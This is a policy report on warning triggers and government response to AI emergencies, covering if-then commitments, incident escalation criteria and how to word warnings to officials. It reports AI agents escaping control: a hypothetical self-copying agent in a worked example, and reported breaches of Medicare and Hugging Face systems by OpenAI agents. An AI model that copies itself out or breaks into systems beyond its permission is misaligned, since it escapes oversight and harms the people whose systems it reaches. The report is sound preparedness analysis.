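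The warning was correct even though the danger disappeared. It cost very little and led astronomers to point more telescopes at the asteroid, including the James Webb Space Telescope. The probability of impact never reached the 10% threshold for preparing on the ground, so no city spent money on a plan it did not need. The case supports graded triggers but is weak evidence about speed, because the groups had nearly eight years before the possible impact. Astronomers everywhere also calculate the probability of impact in much the same way, and AI has no comparable measure.

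#### Money released on a forecast

Aid agencies used to raise most of their money after a disaster. Under forecast-based finance, which the Red Cross and the United Nations have used for floods, storms and droughts, a fund agrees beforehand to pay when a forecast passes a set level. The agencies accept that they will sometimes pay to prepare for a flood that does not come.

Before severe floods in Bangladesh in July 2020, the UN's emergency fund released $5.2 million based on a forecast. A longer-range forecast triggered the preparations, and a shorter-range one triggered the help itself. Researchers later compared households that had received cash with similar households that had not, and found that recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. The comparison was not a randomised trial, but the result is consistent with early money helping people buy food.

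#### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to help poor countries respond to outbreaks. Investors received high interest and would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met the bonds' conditions. For a coronavirus, the conditions included a minimum number of deaths, spread to several countries, continuing growth in cases and 12 weeks since the outbreak began.

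The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The outbreak met the bonds' conditions only at the end of March, and the World Bank announced the payment of about $196 million in mid-April, when the world had recorded about two million cases. The bonds paid nothing for an earlier Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which killed more than 2,000 people, because too few people had died in a second country.

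Investors in the bonds stood to lose money on a false alarm, so the contract required deaths that anyone could verify before the bonds paid out. By then, the money could avert much less harm. In Bangladesh, the money was released on a forecast, which meant accepting that the forecast would occasionally be wrong. A government that waits for confirmed harm before responding to an escaped AI model would build in the same delay as the bonds.

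### Developers' if-then commitments

AI companies have triggers of their own, called if-then commitments. A company promises to introduce a set of safeguards if a model has a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These commitments do not require anyone to predict when the capability will arrive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as a key part of developers' safety frameworks. It also says that several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show the models had crossed a threshold.

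Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies followed. Part of Anthropic's framework worked as intended. In May 2025 the company introduced stricter protections against the theft of its models and their use for chemical or biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It was still unsure whether its models had passed the threshold, and Anthropic (2026) says it took a precautionary approach. Being unable to rule out the danger was enough reason to start the safeguards, which the company could afford.

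On 24 February 2026, a rewritten version of the framework dropped its more demanding commitment, an implied pledge that Anthropic would pause training and release if it could not keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic said that the evidence about thresholds was too ambiguous to persuade others, that governments were prioritizing competitiveness, and that one company could not meet the highest safeguards alone. It also argued that if it slowed down by itself, less careful developers might take the lead.

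Williams and Freund, of the governance research organisation GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge had always been weaker than it looked, because a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They also report Anthropic's argument that the pledge gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could have forced a pause. They were critical at first but came to think that honesty about the limits was better than a promise the company would not keep.

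Anthropic wrote the pledge's threshold, ran the tests, judged the results and would have borne the cost of a pause. No regulator could have made it stop, and nobody outside the company would have had the evidence to say that it should. The outcome is unsurprising under the cost-loss rule. The safeguards of May 2025 were cheap enough for the company to adopt on uncertain evidence, while a pause would have been expensive and, if rivals carried on, would have averted little harm.

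Anthropic can still slow down when it chooses. In November 2026 it postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that no safety incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models as well. The company may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The delay is a real sacrifice in a market where leading US companies are often only a few months apart. But an outsider could not have predicted it from a published threshold, and cannot tell what would end it.

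The company's chief executive now wants legal enforcement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would require testing, place independent evaluators inside the companies, and set speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Mathur reports that regulators could block both training and release if they judged the risk unacceptable.

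Even an enforced commitment would cover only the developer's part of the response. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' thresholds trigger developers' measures, and that nobody has specified what the state should do at the same moment. A government could attach its own inexpensive steps to those thresholds now. For example, when a company announces that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, the lead agency could confirm its emergency contacts at the company and check that it has the legal power to act.

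### Deciding which incidents need a response

Developers' thresholds mostly concern a model's capabilities. A government also needs triggers for what a model has done, and the RAND report found no clear ones for loss of control. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built criteria for one part of this problem, deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination.

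Their scheme has eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order. The assessor first checks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident is in scope. Under the third criterion, the assessor immediately escalates three kinds of event, whether or not anyone has been harmed: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. The assessor then considers whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether a near-miss has exposed a weakness that other systems share.

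The team applied the criteria to ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" (share information), and three as "discard". The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used an AI coding tool.

One discarded case shows a risk of asking about AI's role first. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged a user's violent conversations, and the user went on to carry out a school shooting. The scheme discards the case because AI was a possible source of warning rather than a cause of the attack. It also discards an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which AI's involvement was unconfirmed. A government that borrowed the scheme would need to provisionally keep cases where AI's role is still unconfirmed.

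The exercise also exposed faults in existing laws. California's law counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may see the theft but never see the harm, which happens on somebody else's computers. International health rules avoid this mistake by requiring countries to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues argue for acting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result.

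Under the third criterion, officials handling the Medicare breach would have first asked whether OpenAI had lost control of its agent, and then rated the damage.

Laws also tend to assess incidents one at a time. Gomez and colleagues cite Grok, xAI's chatbot, whose users generated about 6,700 sexualised images of people without their consent every hour at its peak. Each image might have been rated as moderate, but together they were severe. EU rules for the financial sector already require firms to add up computer incidents with the same cause. A similar rule for AI agents could treat a run of small break-ins as evidence of one larger failure.

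Definitions can also be too vague or too demanding. The EU's AI Act counts certain breaches of fundamental-rights law as serious incidents, but a developer cannot easily detect such breaches in its own data. California's threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, so many serious incidents would fall below it. The EU's financial rules are a useful compromise, with criteria such as more than 100,000 affected clients or a disruption lasting over 24 hours.

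The team applied criteria it had designed itself to only ten incidents, whose outcomes it already knew. It acknowledges that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. Its findings about the wording of the laws are stronger than its evidence that the scheme would work during an emergency.

### What carries over from personal plans

Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 review combined 94 tests of if-then plans, such as "if it is Tuesday at noon, I will go to the clinic", and found that they produced a medium-to-large improvement in how often people reached their goals. In a later experiment at a large US company, asking employees to write down the date and time they planned to get a flu shot raised the share who got one from about 33% to 37%. These results are better evidence for triggers than the finding that people procrastinate without them, but the actions were mostly easy and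 people already wanted to take them.

Being specific is the part most likely to carry over to governments. A plan works by linking an obvious signal to a definite action, so nobody has to deliberate when the signal appears. The nuclear rules do the same for an organisation. "Convene the response team within an hour of a developer reporting stolen weights" is specific in this way, unlike "respond proportionately to serious AI incidents".

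But the person who makes a personal plan also notices the signal and carries out the action, and a signal such as the day of the week is not open to dispute. In a government or a company, different people do these jobs, and some of them may lose money, authority or votes if the trigger is met.

#### Disputed readings

Anthropic found that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either.

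Agreement is harder still when each company has its own threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the extra harm expected, so a model could cross the first but not the second. Anthropic's framework has had no cyber threshold since the February rewrite. These differences pressure the stricter companies to match the weakest.

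The paper proposes a common minimum threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, set at five times the normal pace of progress for at least three months. This is equivalent to Anthropic's threshold of two years' progress in one year, because three months at five times the normal pace yield 15 months of progress, and the other nine months at the normal pace bring the total to 24.

Anterola and colleagues then tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, against their threshold. It scored 161 on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 145 for a model released 134 days earlier. That is a gain of about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16, so the model did not cross the threshold. Someone who remembered only that Anthropic's threshold was a "doubling" might have concluded that it had. Interpreting the result correctly requires knowing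 how long the faster pace must last and, for Anthropic's threshold, whether AI plausibly caused it.

Uncertainty about a shared threshold can also stop people from cooperating. Mengesha's *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a disaster. When they did not know where the disaster threshold lay, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) similarly describes cooperation that depended on whether the uncertainty fell below a critical range. These games had small stakes, but the reasoning applies to companies deciding whether to pause, since each has less reason to do so if it doubts that the others will.

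A government cannot remove the ambiguity about whether a trigger has been met, but it can decide beforehand who will make that judgment and by when. One option is to name an independent body that must give its assessment within a fixed time. If the body cannot rule out that the trigger has been met, the government would take minor steps but not drastic ones.

#### Redefined thresholds

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model had not crossed the threshold of being able to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. According to its version log (Anthropic, 2026), the company added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in its rewritten framework. The only one left for AI research was a doubling of progress, previously the next level up.

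Anthropic gave other reasons for the rewrite, and some later changes were improvements. In April it clarified that "doubling" referred to AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In May it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Thresholds for a new technology will need corrections, but when a company rewrites its own thresholds, outsiders find it hard to tell whether it is correcting them or evading them. US nuclear plants need the regulator's approval before they adopt a different scheme of action levels. A government could require developers to report how each new model measures against both the old and new wording for a year after any change.

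A threshold can also become more permissive without any change to its wording. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that many companies measure a new model's danger against existing models, and warns that this can gradually normalise intolerable risks. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, none may ever cross the threshold. Comparing each model with what people could do without AI would avoid this.

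#### Indicators that lag behind the hazard

Measurements of AI arrive late because testing takes time. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models helped with biological work, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The measure that Anterola and colleagues propose is also late, as they acknowledge, because it detects faster progress only after that progress has happened. A company could stay below the threshold by delaying a release.

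*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic dealt with this problem in its stock market listing documents. It is a newsletter article co-authored by a bot, but it quotes the filings directly. In October 2026 the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. In early November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it declared its doubling threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

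METR, an outside organisation, calculated from Anthropic's unpublished figures that AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the threshold of 2. It thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. Waiting for a clear 2.0 would have meant ignoring a danger nearly as great.

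Acting on a forecast solves the problem of lag but makes the trigger harder to check. Anthropic's published documents do not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and it withheld some of its forecasts, saying they could help competitors. A government could ask to see such forecasts in confidence. It could then use two triggers, as the agencies in Bangladesh did. A credible forecast that a threshold is near would start preparations, such as placing evaluators inside the company and drafting legal orders. The government would order the company to stop training or shut down a service only after a measured result or an incident.

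## Warning officials: what to say and who should say it

A trigger has no effect until someone reports that its condition has been met and the official who receives the report understands and believes it. Both the wording of the report and who sends it affect what the official does. Most research on wording concerns warnings to residents. The evidence on officials comes mainly from histories of intelligence warnings and one large experiment with mayors.

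### Five things to include

A good public warning covers five topics: the hazard, the place, the time, the recommended action and the source. In *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, Mileti and Peek (2000) show how to word each one after an accident at a nuclear plant and explain what goes wrong when one is missing.

A warning that radioactive material might escape should also explain that the material would drift downwind like a cloud, so that people know what they are protecting themselves from and why they should close their car windows. Officials should name the streets at risk and tell everyone else that they are safe and why, because people who leave unnecessarily can block the roads. Evacuation instructions should include a route and a destination, since some people think "evacuate" means going into the front yard. Officials should also give a deadline for leaving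 and name the scientists and officials behind the advice.

Of the five, guidance and the time left before impact seem to matter most. In US tests of mobile phone alerts, researchers found that both greatly helped people understand a warning, believe it and decide what to do. The alerts gave the time at which the message expired, and the researchers told the National Academies committee that stating how long people had left would be better.

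Officials need the same five things as residents, though partly for other reasons. They need the place to know which agency has authority, and the time to know whether a minister can wait for a lawyer. The two audiences differ most in the guidance they need, because residents are told what to do, while officials have to choose an action and may have to defend it later. Scolobig, Potter and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Warning with Decision and Action*, write that emergency professionals look for extra information about the hazard, whereas members of the public mostly want to know how it will affect them and what to do. A warning to an official should therefore include the reasons for the recommended action and its drawbacks.

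### Warnings that governments heeded or missed

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl compares attacks that succeeded with attacks that intelligence helped to stop. He finds that stopping an attack depended on precise, tactical intelligence and on decision-makers who were willing to listen. Tactical intelligence covers who will carry out a particular attack, where and when, while strategic warning is more general, such as a report that a country is becoming more hostile. Dahl's finding challenges the usual explanation for successful surprise attacks, which is that the warnings got lost among irrelevant reports or that nobody had the imagination to connect them.

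Dahl's comparison of Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway, six months later, shows why he gives so much weight to whether the listener is receptive. In both cases, US intelligence officers analysed the information they had and presented it. Admiral Nimitz was receptive to warnings of an attack from aircraft carriers before Midway, unlike the commanders before Pearl Harbor. For terrorist attacks, including the 1998 embassy bombings and those of 11 September 2001, Dahl puts more of the blame on a lack of specific intelligence.

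Dahl makes a similar argument about Covid-19 in Just Security's *Lessons from COVID-19*. In January 2019 the US Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, warned of a global pandemic. In the same assessment he also warned of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, competition between great powers and environmental change, so a policymaker who wanted to act would not have known where to start. A year later, as the virus spread, briefers told President Trump that it "did not appear that deadly".

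General statements that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe are strategic warnings of this kind. They may persuade a government to fund a duty officer or draft legal powers, but on Dahl's evidence they are unlikely to make anyone order a shutdown.

Meyer, De Franco and Otto are more critical of the people who warn in *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019). They examined warnings to the United States, the UK, Germany and three international organisations about the conflicts in Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They conclude that earlier researchers counted too many documents as warnings and exaggerated how persuasive those warnings were. Most of the analysis governments received was not clearly presented as a warning, or the warning was hedged or buried. Meyer and Otto had already argued in *How to warn* (2016) for separating signs of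 trouble from actual warnings. In King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), Meyer disputes accounts that mainly blame leaders for being unreceptive or lacking political will.

The studies disagree partly because they cover different kinds of cases. Dahl studied attacks on a country whose own intelligence services were responsible for warning it, and whose leaders had strong reasons to stop the attacks. Meyer and colleagues studied foreign wars, where intervening was optional and expensive, so leaders needed more persuading. An AI emergency could be like either. A minister would probably need little persuading to protect the country's own power grid, but might need a lot to restrict a profitable company because of harm that may occur abroad.

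Both accounts imply that a vague warning will probably fail. However, they examine cases whose outcomes were already known, and hindsight can make an ambiguous memo look clearer than it did at the time. Researchers also couldn't send a vague version of the same warning to one government and a specific version to another.

### The Brazilian mayors

The existing experiments on governments concern ordinary policy. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities, which holds a convention for newly elected mayors. In 2016 they randomly chose 881 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session and 937 not to invite. The presenter described a simple policy, sending taxpayers a reminder letter, and explained how much it had increased payment in earlier trials. The mayors also saw a sample letter and received a printed summary.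 Of those invited, 37.9% attended.

Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities. In the uninvited group, 31.7% used reminders. Attending the session raised this by an estimated 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3), with a plausible range from about zero to about 21. Most of the invited mayors did not attend, so this implies a gain of only about 4 points across everyone invited.

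The information also spread within local governments. Tax officials whose mayors attended had more accurate beliefs about the letters, perhaps because the mayors had something on paper to pass on.

The session had several features of a good warning, including a specific action, a trusted host and an audience with the power to act. But reminder letters are cheap, easy and politically harmless, and the mayors had more than a year to introduce them. Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that the recommendation would have worked as well without the evidence. The experiment suggests that a short briefing could get some agencies to name a contact point for AI incidents. It is much weaker evidence about whether a minister would order a cloud company to disconnect its customers the same afternoon.

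In a second experiment, 764 officials from 579 municipalities could pay, in lottery tickets, to learn what studies had found about programmes for young children. About a quarter did not change their beliefs after seeing a result. Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but less than the statistics justified. One study had about 11 times as many participants as another, so it should have received about 11 times the weight relative to their prior beliefs, but they gave it 1.8 times. Anyone warning officials should therefore explain how strong the evidence is and not expect them to work it out from the details.

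On average, the Brazilian officials did not favour results that confirmed their existing views, unlike the Danish councillors who had to justify their judgements about public and private care. The Brazilians answered privately, on a tablet, about a subject that does not seem to have divided them by party. That is a reason to give officials a specific AI warning in private, before they take a public position on it.

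### Rewriting a vague warning

Suppose an AI company discovers at 11.30am that one of its agents has copied itself to outside computers. The first message uses language a cautious company might choose, and the second covers the five topics and how confident the company is.

| Topic | Vague version | Actionable version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | We have detected anomalous behaviour in an advanced model. | An AI agent that we were testing has copied itself to computers we do not control. From there it could break into poorly protected systems. |
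| Place | Some third-party infrastructure may be affected. | We have found copies on four servers at one cloud company in Ireland. We have checked two of the five cloud companies it could reach. Our public chatbot has no connection with this agent. |
| Time | The situation is evolving. | The first copy appeared at 2.10am and another has appeared every three hours. We expect the next at 2.10pm. |
| Action | We recommend heightened vigilance. | Please get the cloud company to cut the four servers off from the internet by 2pm and preserve what is on them. Cutting off the whole data centre would also stop two hospitals' booking systems. |
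| Confidence | We cannot rule out wider impacts. | We are certain about the four copies because the cloud company's records match ours. We think there is a 20% chance (1 in 5) of copies elsewhere, but our confidence is low until we have checked the other three companies. |
| Source | We take safety extremely seriously. | This comes from our head of security, whose direct number is below. The national AI institute has seen the records and agrees about the four copies. We will ring at 1pm even if nothing has changed. |

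The official can now explain the danger to a minister and knows whom to ring. Unlike the word "evolving", the deadline gives the official a reason to interrupt a meeting. The request is for the smallest action that might work, and the official can weigh it against the drawbacks of the larger one. The promised call at 1pm should also reduce milling, because nobody has to ring round for news before then.

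A company might not know all this in the first hour, but it should send the message anyway and list what it does not know. Mileti and Peek recommend specific wording even when the facts are uncertain, such as telling people that nobody knows which buildings are safest but that staying indoors is safer than leaving. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI instead waited to report to Australia until it could give a detailed account.

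Companies have reasons to prefer vague warnings. A specific statement may turn out to be wrong, and a court or regulator could later use it against the company. A government that wants specific warnings could promise not to penalise honest errors in a first report, as long as the company corrects them promptly.

Officials can interpret even a specific warning differently. Argentina's weather service gave several decision-makers the same written warning and asked each to draw the area it covered on a map. According to Scolobig and colleagues, each interpreted it very differently. The service then redesigned its warnings with maps, traffic-light colours, simpler names and published thresholds. An AI institute could run a similar test in an afternoon. It could give a draft warning to officials from the energy, health and interior ministries, ask each to list the systems at risk and the first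 call they would make, and revise the wording if the lists differ.

### Stating uncertainty

Mileti and Peek advise warning the public with certainty, even about what is uncertain. In their example, officials tell residents that they can't know whether a reactor will explode but have decided that everyone within two miles should leave. This suits residents because the officials have already made the decision. An official who still has to decide needs to know how likely the event is, to weigh the expected benefit of acting against the drawbacks. A warning to officials can therefore be definite about the recommended step, but must not make the evidence sound stronger than it is.

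An official also needs to know how good the evidence is, which is separate from how likely the danger is. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but a 50% estimate that an escaped agent is still running might rest on one unreliable log, and another hour's work could move it to 5% or 95%. US intelligence agencies describe their confidence as high, moderate or low, and according to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* they do so to avoid giving leaders a false sense of precision. Low confidence is a reason to make a quick check, alongside the small early steps that a graded trigger already allows.

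An AI warning that includes a probability should give it as both a percentage and odds, and should state the confidence level, the reason for that confidence level, and the finding that would change the estimate.

### False alarms and trust

People sometimes delay or hedge warnings for fear of crying wolf. Huang, Lindell and Prater's hurricane review found no cry-wolf effect, but *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. The findings may differ because tornado warnings are much more frequent than hurricane evacuation orders, so people have more chances to learn to ignore them.

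In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) gave participants a task closer to an official's job: deciding each night whether to pay to treat a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer that sometimes raised false alarms. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both the decisions and people's willingness to follow the advice. The stakes were small and the participants were not officials, but the result suggests that an AI institute would gain more from giving probabilities than from withholding its weaker warnings to protect its record.

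Governments can distrust a source for much longer than these studies lasted. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) describes how the United States warned its allies before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The warnings were accurate and the Biden administration accepted them, but the French and German governments remained unconvinced. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave overland. A major reason for the doubt was the American intelligence failure over Iraq almost 20 years earlier, and the US had also failed to foresee the fall of Kabul in 2021. A French insider said officials considered American intelligence prone to political manipulation.

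Hurricane forecasters are rarely suspected of dishonesty, which may explain why one mistake can damage trust in a government much more than an unnecessary evacuation damages trust in a forecaster. People can forgive an error if they believe the source was honest. Mileti and Peek write that people who suspect they are not getting the whole truth may stop believing later messages from the same source. The comparison with hurricanes is only suggestive, since the Iraq case differs in many other ways, including the war that followed.

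A warning that works can also look like a false alarm. If the cloud company disconnects the four servers and nothing else happens, critics may conclude that nothing would have happened anyway. Once it is safe, the sender can limit the damage to its credibility by publishing the evidence and how likely the harm had seemed. Over many warnings, outsiders could check whether about 20% of the harms given a 20% chance occurred. AI emergencies will hopefully be too rare for that, but an institute could start building a record now by forecasting smaller incidents.

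### Who should deliver the warning

The advice to warn the public through several kinds of sources also applies to warning governments, because none of the likely sources of an AI warning is both fully informed and free of apparent ulterior motives.

The developer has the logs and can usually explain the system best, but its commercial interests can distort a warning in either direction. It may play down a breach to protect its reputation, and officials may suspect it of exaggerating to advertise a powerful product or to win rules that burden its rivals. The developer may also not know that its system is responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being evaluated broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were responsible, according to Oman Observer's *Warning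 lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and contained it. A government should therefore also accept warnings from the organisation under attack, even when that organisation can't identify the attacker.

Government AI institutes have no product to sell, can talk to ministers as colleagues, and have access to secret material. But they depend on developers for much of their information and on ministers for their budgets, which may make it awkward to bring bad news about an industry the government is promoting. They also need to be kept informed, as Australia's institute was not during the Medicare breach.

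An outside evaluator such as METR can contradict a developer without risking a government budget. However, it usually gets access by agreement with the developer, which limits how much it sees and for how long, and a minister may never have heard of it. Evaluators' warnings will probably carry more weight if the national institute has already told ministers about them.

Allied agencies can pass on intelligence that nobody else has and reach the right counterpart quickly. But they often can't show their evidence without exposing a source, so the recipient has to rely on their reputation. The United States' reputation wasn't enough to persuade Paris and Berlin, even though its intelligence was right.

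Departing employees may know things that a company has not disclosed. Giving up a salary or shares to speak suggests that their concern is sincere, but not that it is correct. They may have incomplete information, and what they know soon goes out of date. Confidentiality agreements can also limit them to general statements, which are the easiest to ignore. Meyer and colleagues' *Warning about War* distinguishes warnings that analysts and diplomats send up through a government from those that campaigners and journalists send in from outside. Former employees have the disadvantage of warning from outside, even when they know as much as the analysts and diplomats. A government could help by letting them report specifics in confidence to staff who can check them.

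The sources work best together. In the invented warning, the company gives the facts and the institute confirms the most important one. This is useful only if the confirmation is quick and adds something. An institute that only reads the company's own logs can check the company's interpretation but can't detect errors in the logs. The cloud company's records are better confirmation because they come from separate machines.

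Trust is also easier to establish before an emergency than during one. Mileti and Peek write that how well people deal with each other in normal times is one of the better predictors of how well they communicate in a crisis, and they suggest building those relationships through practice exercises, social events and even sports teams.

The Oman Observer article, whose author ran CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes a more formal arrangement in which a council of AI companies' technical leaders and senior security officials would review incidents and near-misses each week. The council would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what to do if it were true. Its assessment would go to one senior White House official with authority to order tests, convene an emergency response and raise the gravest risks with the president. The author says CISA's collaboration with technology companies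 showed that fierce competitors will cooperate on security when the government brings them together.

Regular council meetings would build relationships, and a named official would give everyone someone to warn. But the argument for the council is based on the idea that governments fail because they do not assemble weak signals imaginatively enough, an explanation Dahl disputes. A weekly worst-case story could become another strategic warning that busy leaders learn to skim. The council would be more useful if it spent part of each meeting deciding which specific fact it needed next and who could get it.

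### Conflicting signals

In September 2026 the US government received conflicting advice about AI from people well placed to know. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He called for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic fears losing ground to less careful developers, which gives it a reason to want everyone bound by the same limits. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta had delayed a model over safety and security, which he could cite as evidence that firms can restrain themselves.

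President Trump sided with those who opposed restrictions. Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026) reports that he rejected further safeguards. Later that month he promised never to "stifle" AI, and on the same day he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Opposing restrictions and signing the accord are compatible if one believes that companies can police themselves and that holding the industry back is the greater danger.

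An official who receives a specific incident report in this setting has a reason to hesitate, because ordering a shutdown may look like taking the side that the president rejected. But disagreement doesn't always cause delay. During the Three Mile Island accident, more than 10 times as many people left as officials had advised to leave, and 83% of those who left gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. Families could leave at their own expense and without anyone's approval, but officials usually can't order a shutdown that way.

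Senders can reduce the problem by keeping incident reports separate from arguments about regulation. Readers are more likely to judge the two together if a report ends with a plea for legislation. But a request to disconnect four servers does not depend on whether AI development should slow down, and Amodei's company could be right about the servers even if he is wrong about the pace of progress.

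### When governments wait for one another

Officials who can't settle a question from the evidence look at what their counterparts elsewhere are doing. Sebhatu and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, studied how restrictions such as school closures spread among the mostly rich countries of the OECD. They found that governments followed the lead of others, and that countries with stronger democratic structures were slower to act but more sensitive to what other countries did. This is milling between governments, much like the way county managers in the flood survey paid attention to their neighbours.

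A simple model shows how looking to others before acting can speed up action or prevent it. In Granovetter's (1978) *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, each person joins a crowd once a certain number of others have joined. Suppose 10 governments are deciding whether to block a dangerous AI service. The first acts on its own evidence, the second acts once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on, until all 10 have acted. If the second government instead waits for two others, only the first acts, even though the 10 governments are almost as willing to act as before.

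Copying is therefore most likely to speed up action when an early decision is public, comes from a government that others respect, and is easy enough for them to repeat. It is most likely to delay everyone when each government assumes that another knows more. Such delay is more likely with AI because many of the leading companies are American, so other governments may wait for the US government and take its silence as evidence that nothing is wrong. The US government might be silent because it is still checking, because of domestic politics, or because it has acted in secret. The claim that AI makes delay more likely is an inference from where the companies are, and no study has tested it.

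Copying can also spread a mistake. If one government acts on a false report and nine others follow, newspapers will report that 10 governments believe it, although there is only one piece of evidence. Countries that copy one another may also adopt the same measure in different circumstances, as some did with Covid-19 restrictions.

Governments can tell one another why they acted, as well as what they did, and still respond almost as quickly. A message might read: "We have blocked this service because of the developer's report. We have no evidence of our own." A few governments could also agree in advance to tell one another, within a fixed number of hours of a shared warning, whether they are acting, have checked and found nothing, or have not yet looked. Without these replies, the last two cases look the same to other governments, which may then wait for an assessment that nobody has started.

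## Removing the obstacles to acting

A clear warning from a trusted source does little for an official who lacks the legal power to act on it or the money to respond. Similarly, a household without a car gains more from a bus at the end of its street than from a better-worded alert.

Defaults, meaning what happens if nobody makes a choice, can matter as much as transport or money. Far more staff save for a pension when employers enrol them automatically and let them opt out than when employers ask them to sign up. Some of the best evidence that governments also tend to keep doing what they already do concerns letters from US cities to residents, so it is a better guide to how governments prepare than to how they behave in an emergency.

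### Cities that did not use what worked

Between 2015 and 2019 the Behavioural Insights Team, which began as a unit of the UK government, helped US city departments run randomised trials of small changes to their letters and emails, such as a simpler notice for an unpaid traffic fine. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, asked the departments whether they had used the tested versions since the trials. The departments had done so after 27% of the 73 trials, which took place in 30 cities. Conditions for adoption were unusually favourable, because the changes were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and the cities had already approved them for the trials.

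The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 25% of the changes that had no effect or a harmful one, and 30% of those with a statistically significant benefit. The strongest predictor of adoption was whether the city already sent that kind of message. Cities adopted the change after 14 of the 21 trials that altered an existing letter or email (67%), compared with 6 of the 52 that introduced a new one (12%). The researchers and practitioners the team surveyed had expected a gap of about 11 percentage points, not 55.

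DellaVigna and colleagues attribute most of the gap in adoption between new and existing messages to organisational inertia. Printing costs do not explain the gap, because it was almost the same for online messages. Nor does the quality of the city government, because the gap also appeared between projects in the same city. After trials of new messages, cities that did not adopt them sent nothing. Evidence seemed to matter much more when a message already had a budget, a mailing list and someone responsible for it. Cities adopted 45% of changes to existing messages when the result was not significant and 90% when it was, but this comparison covers only 21 trials. Cities were also not randomly assigned to new or existing messages, so other differences between the projects may have contributed to the results.

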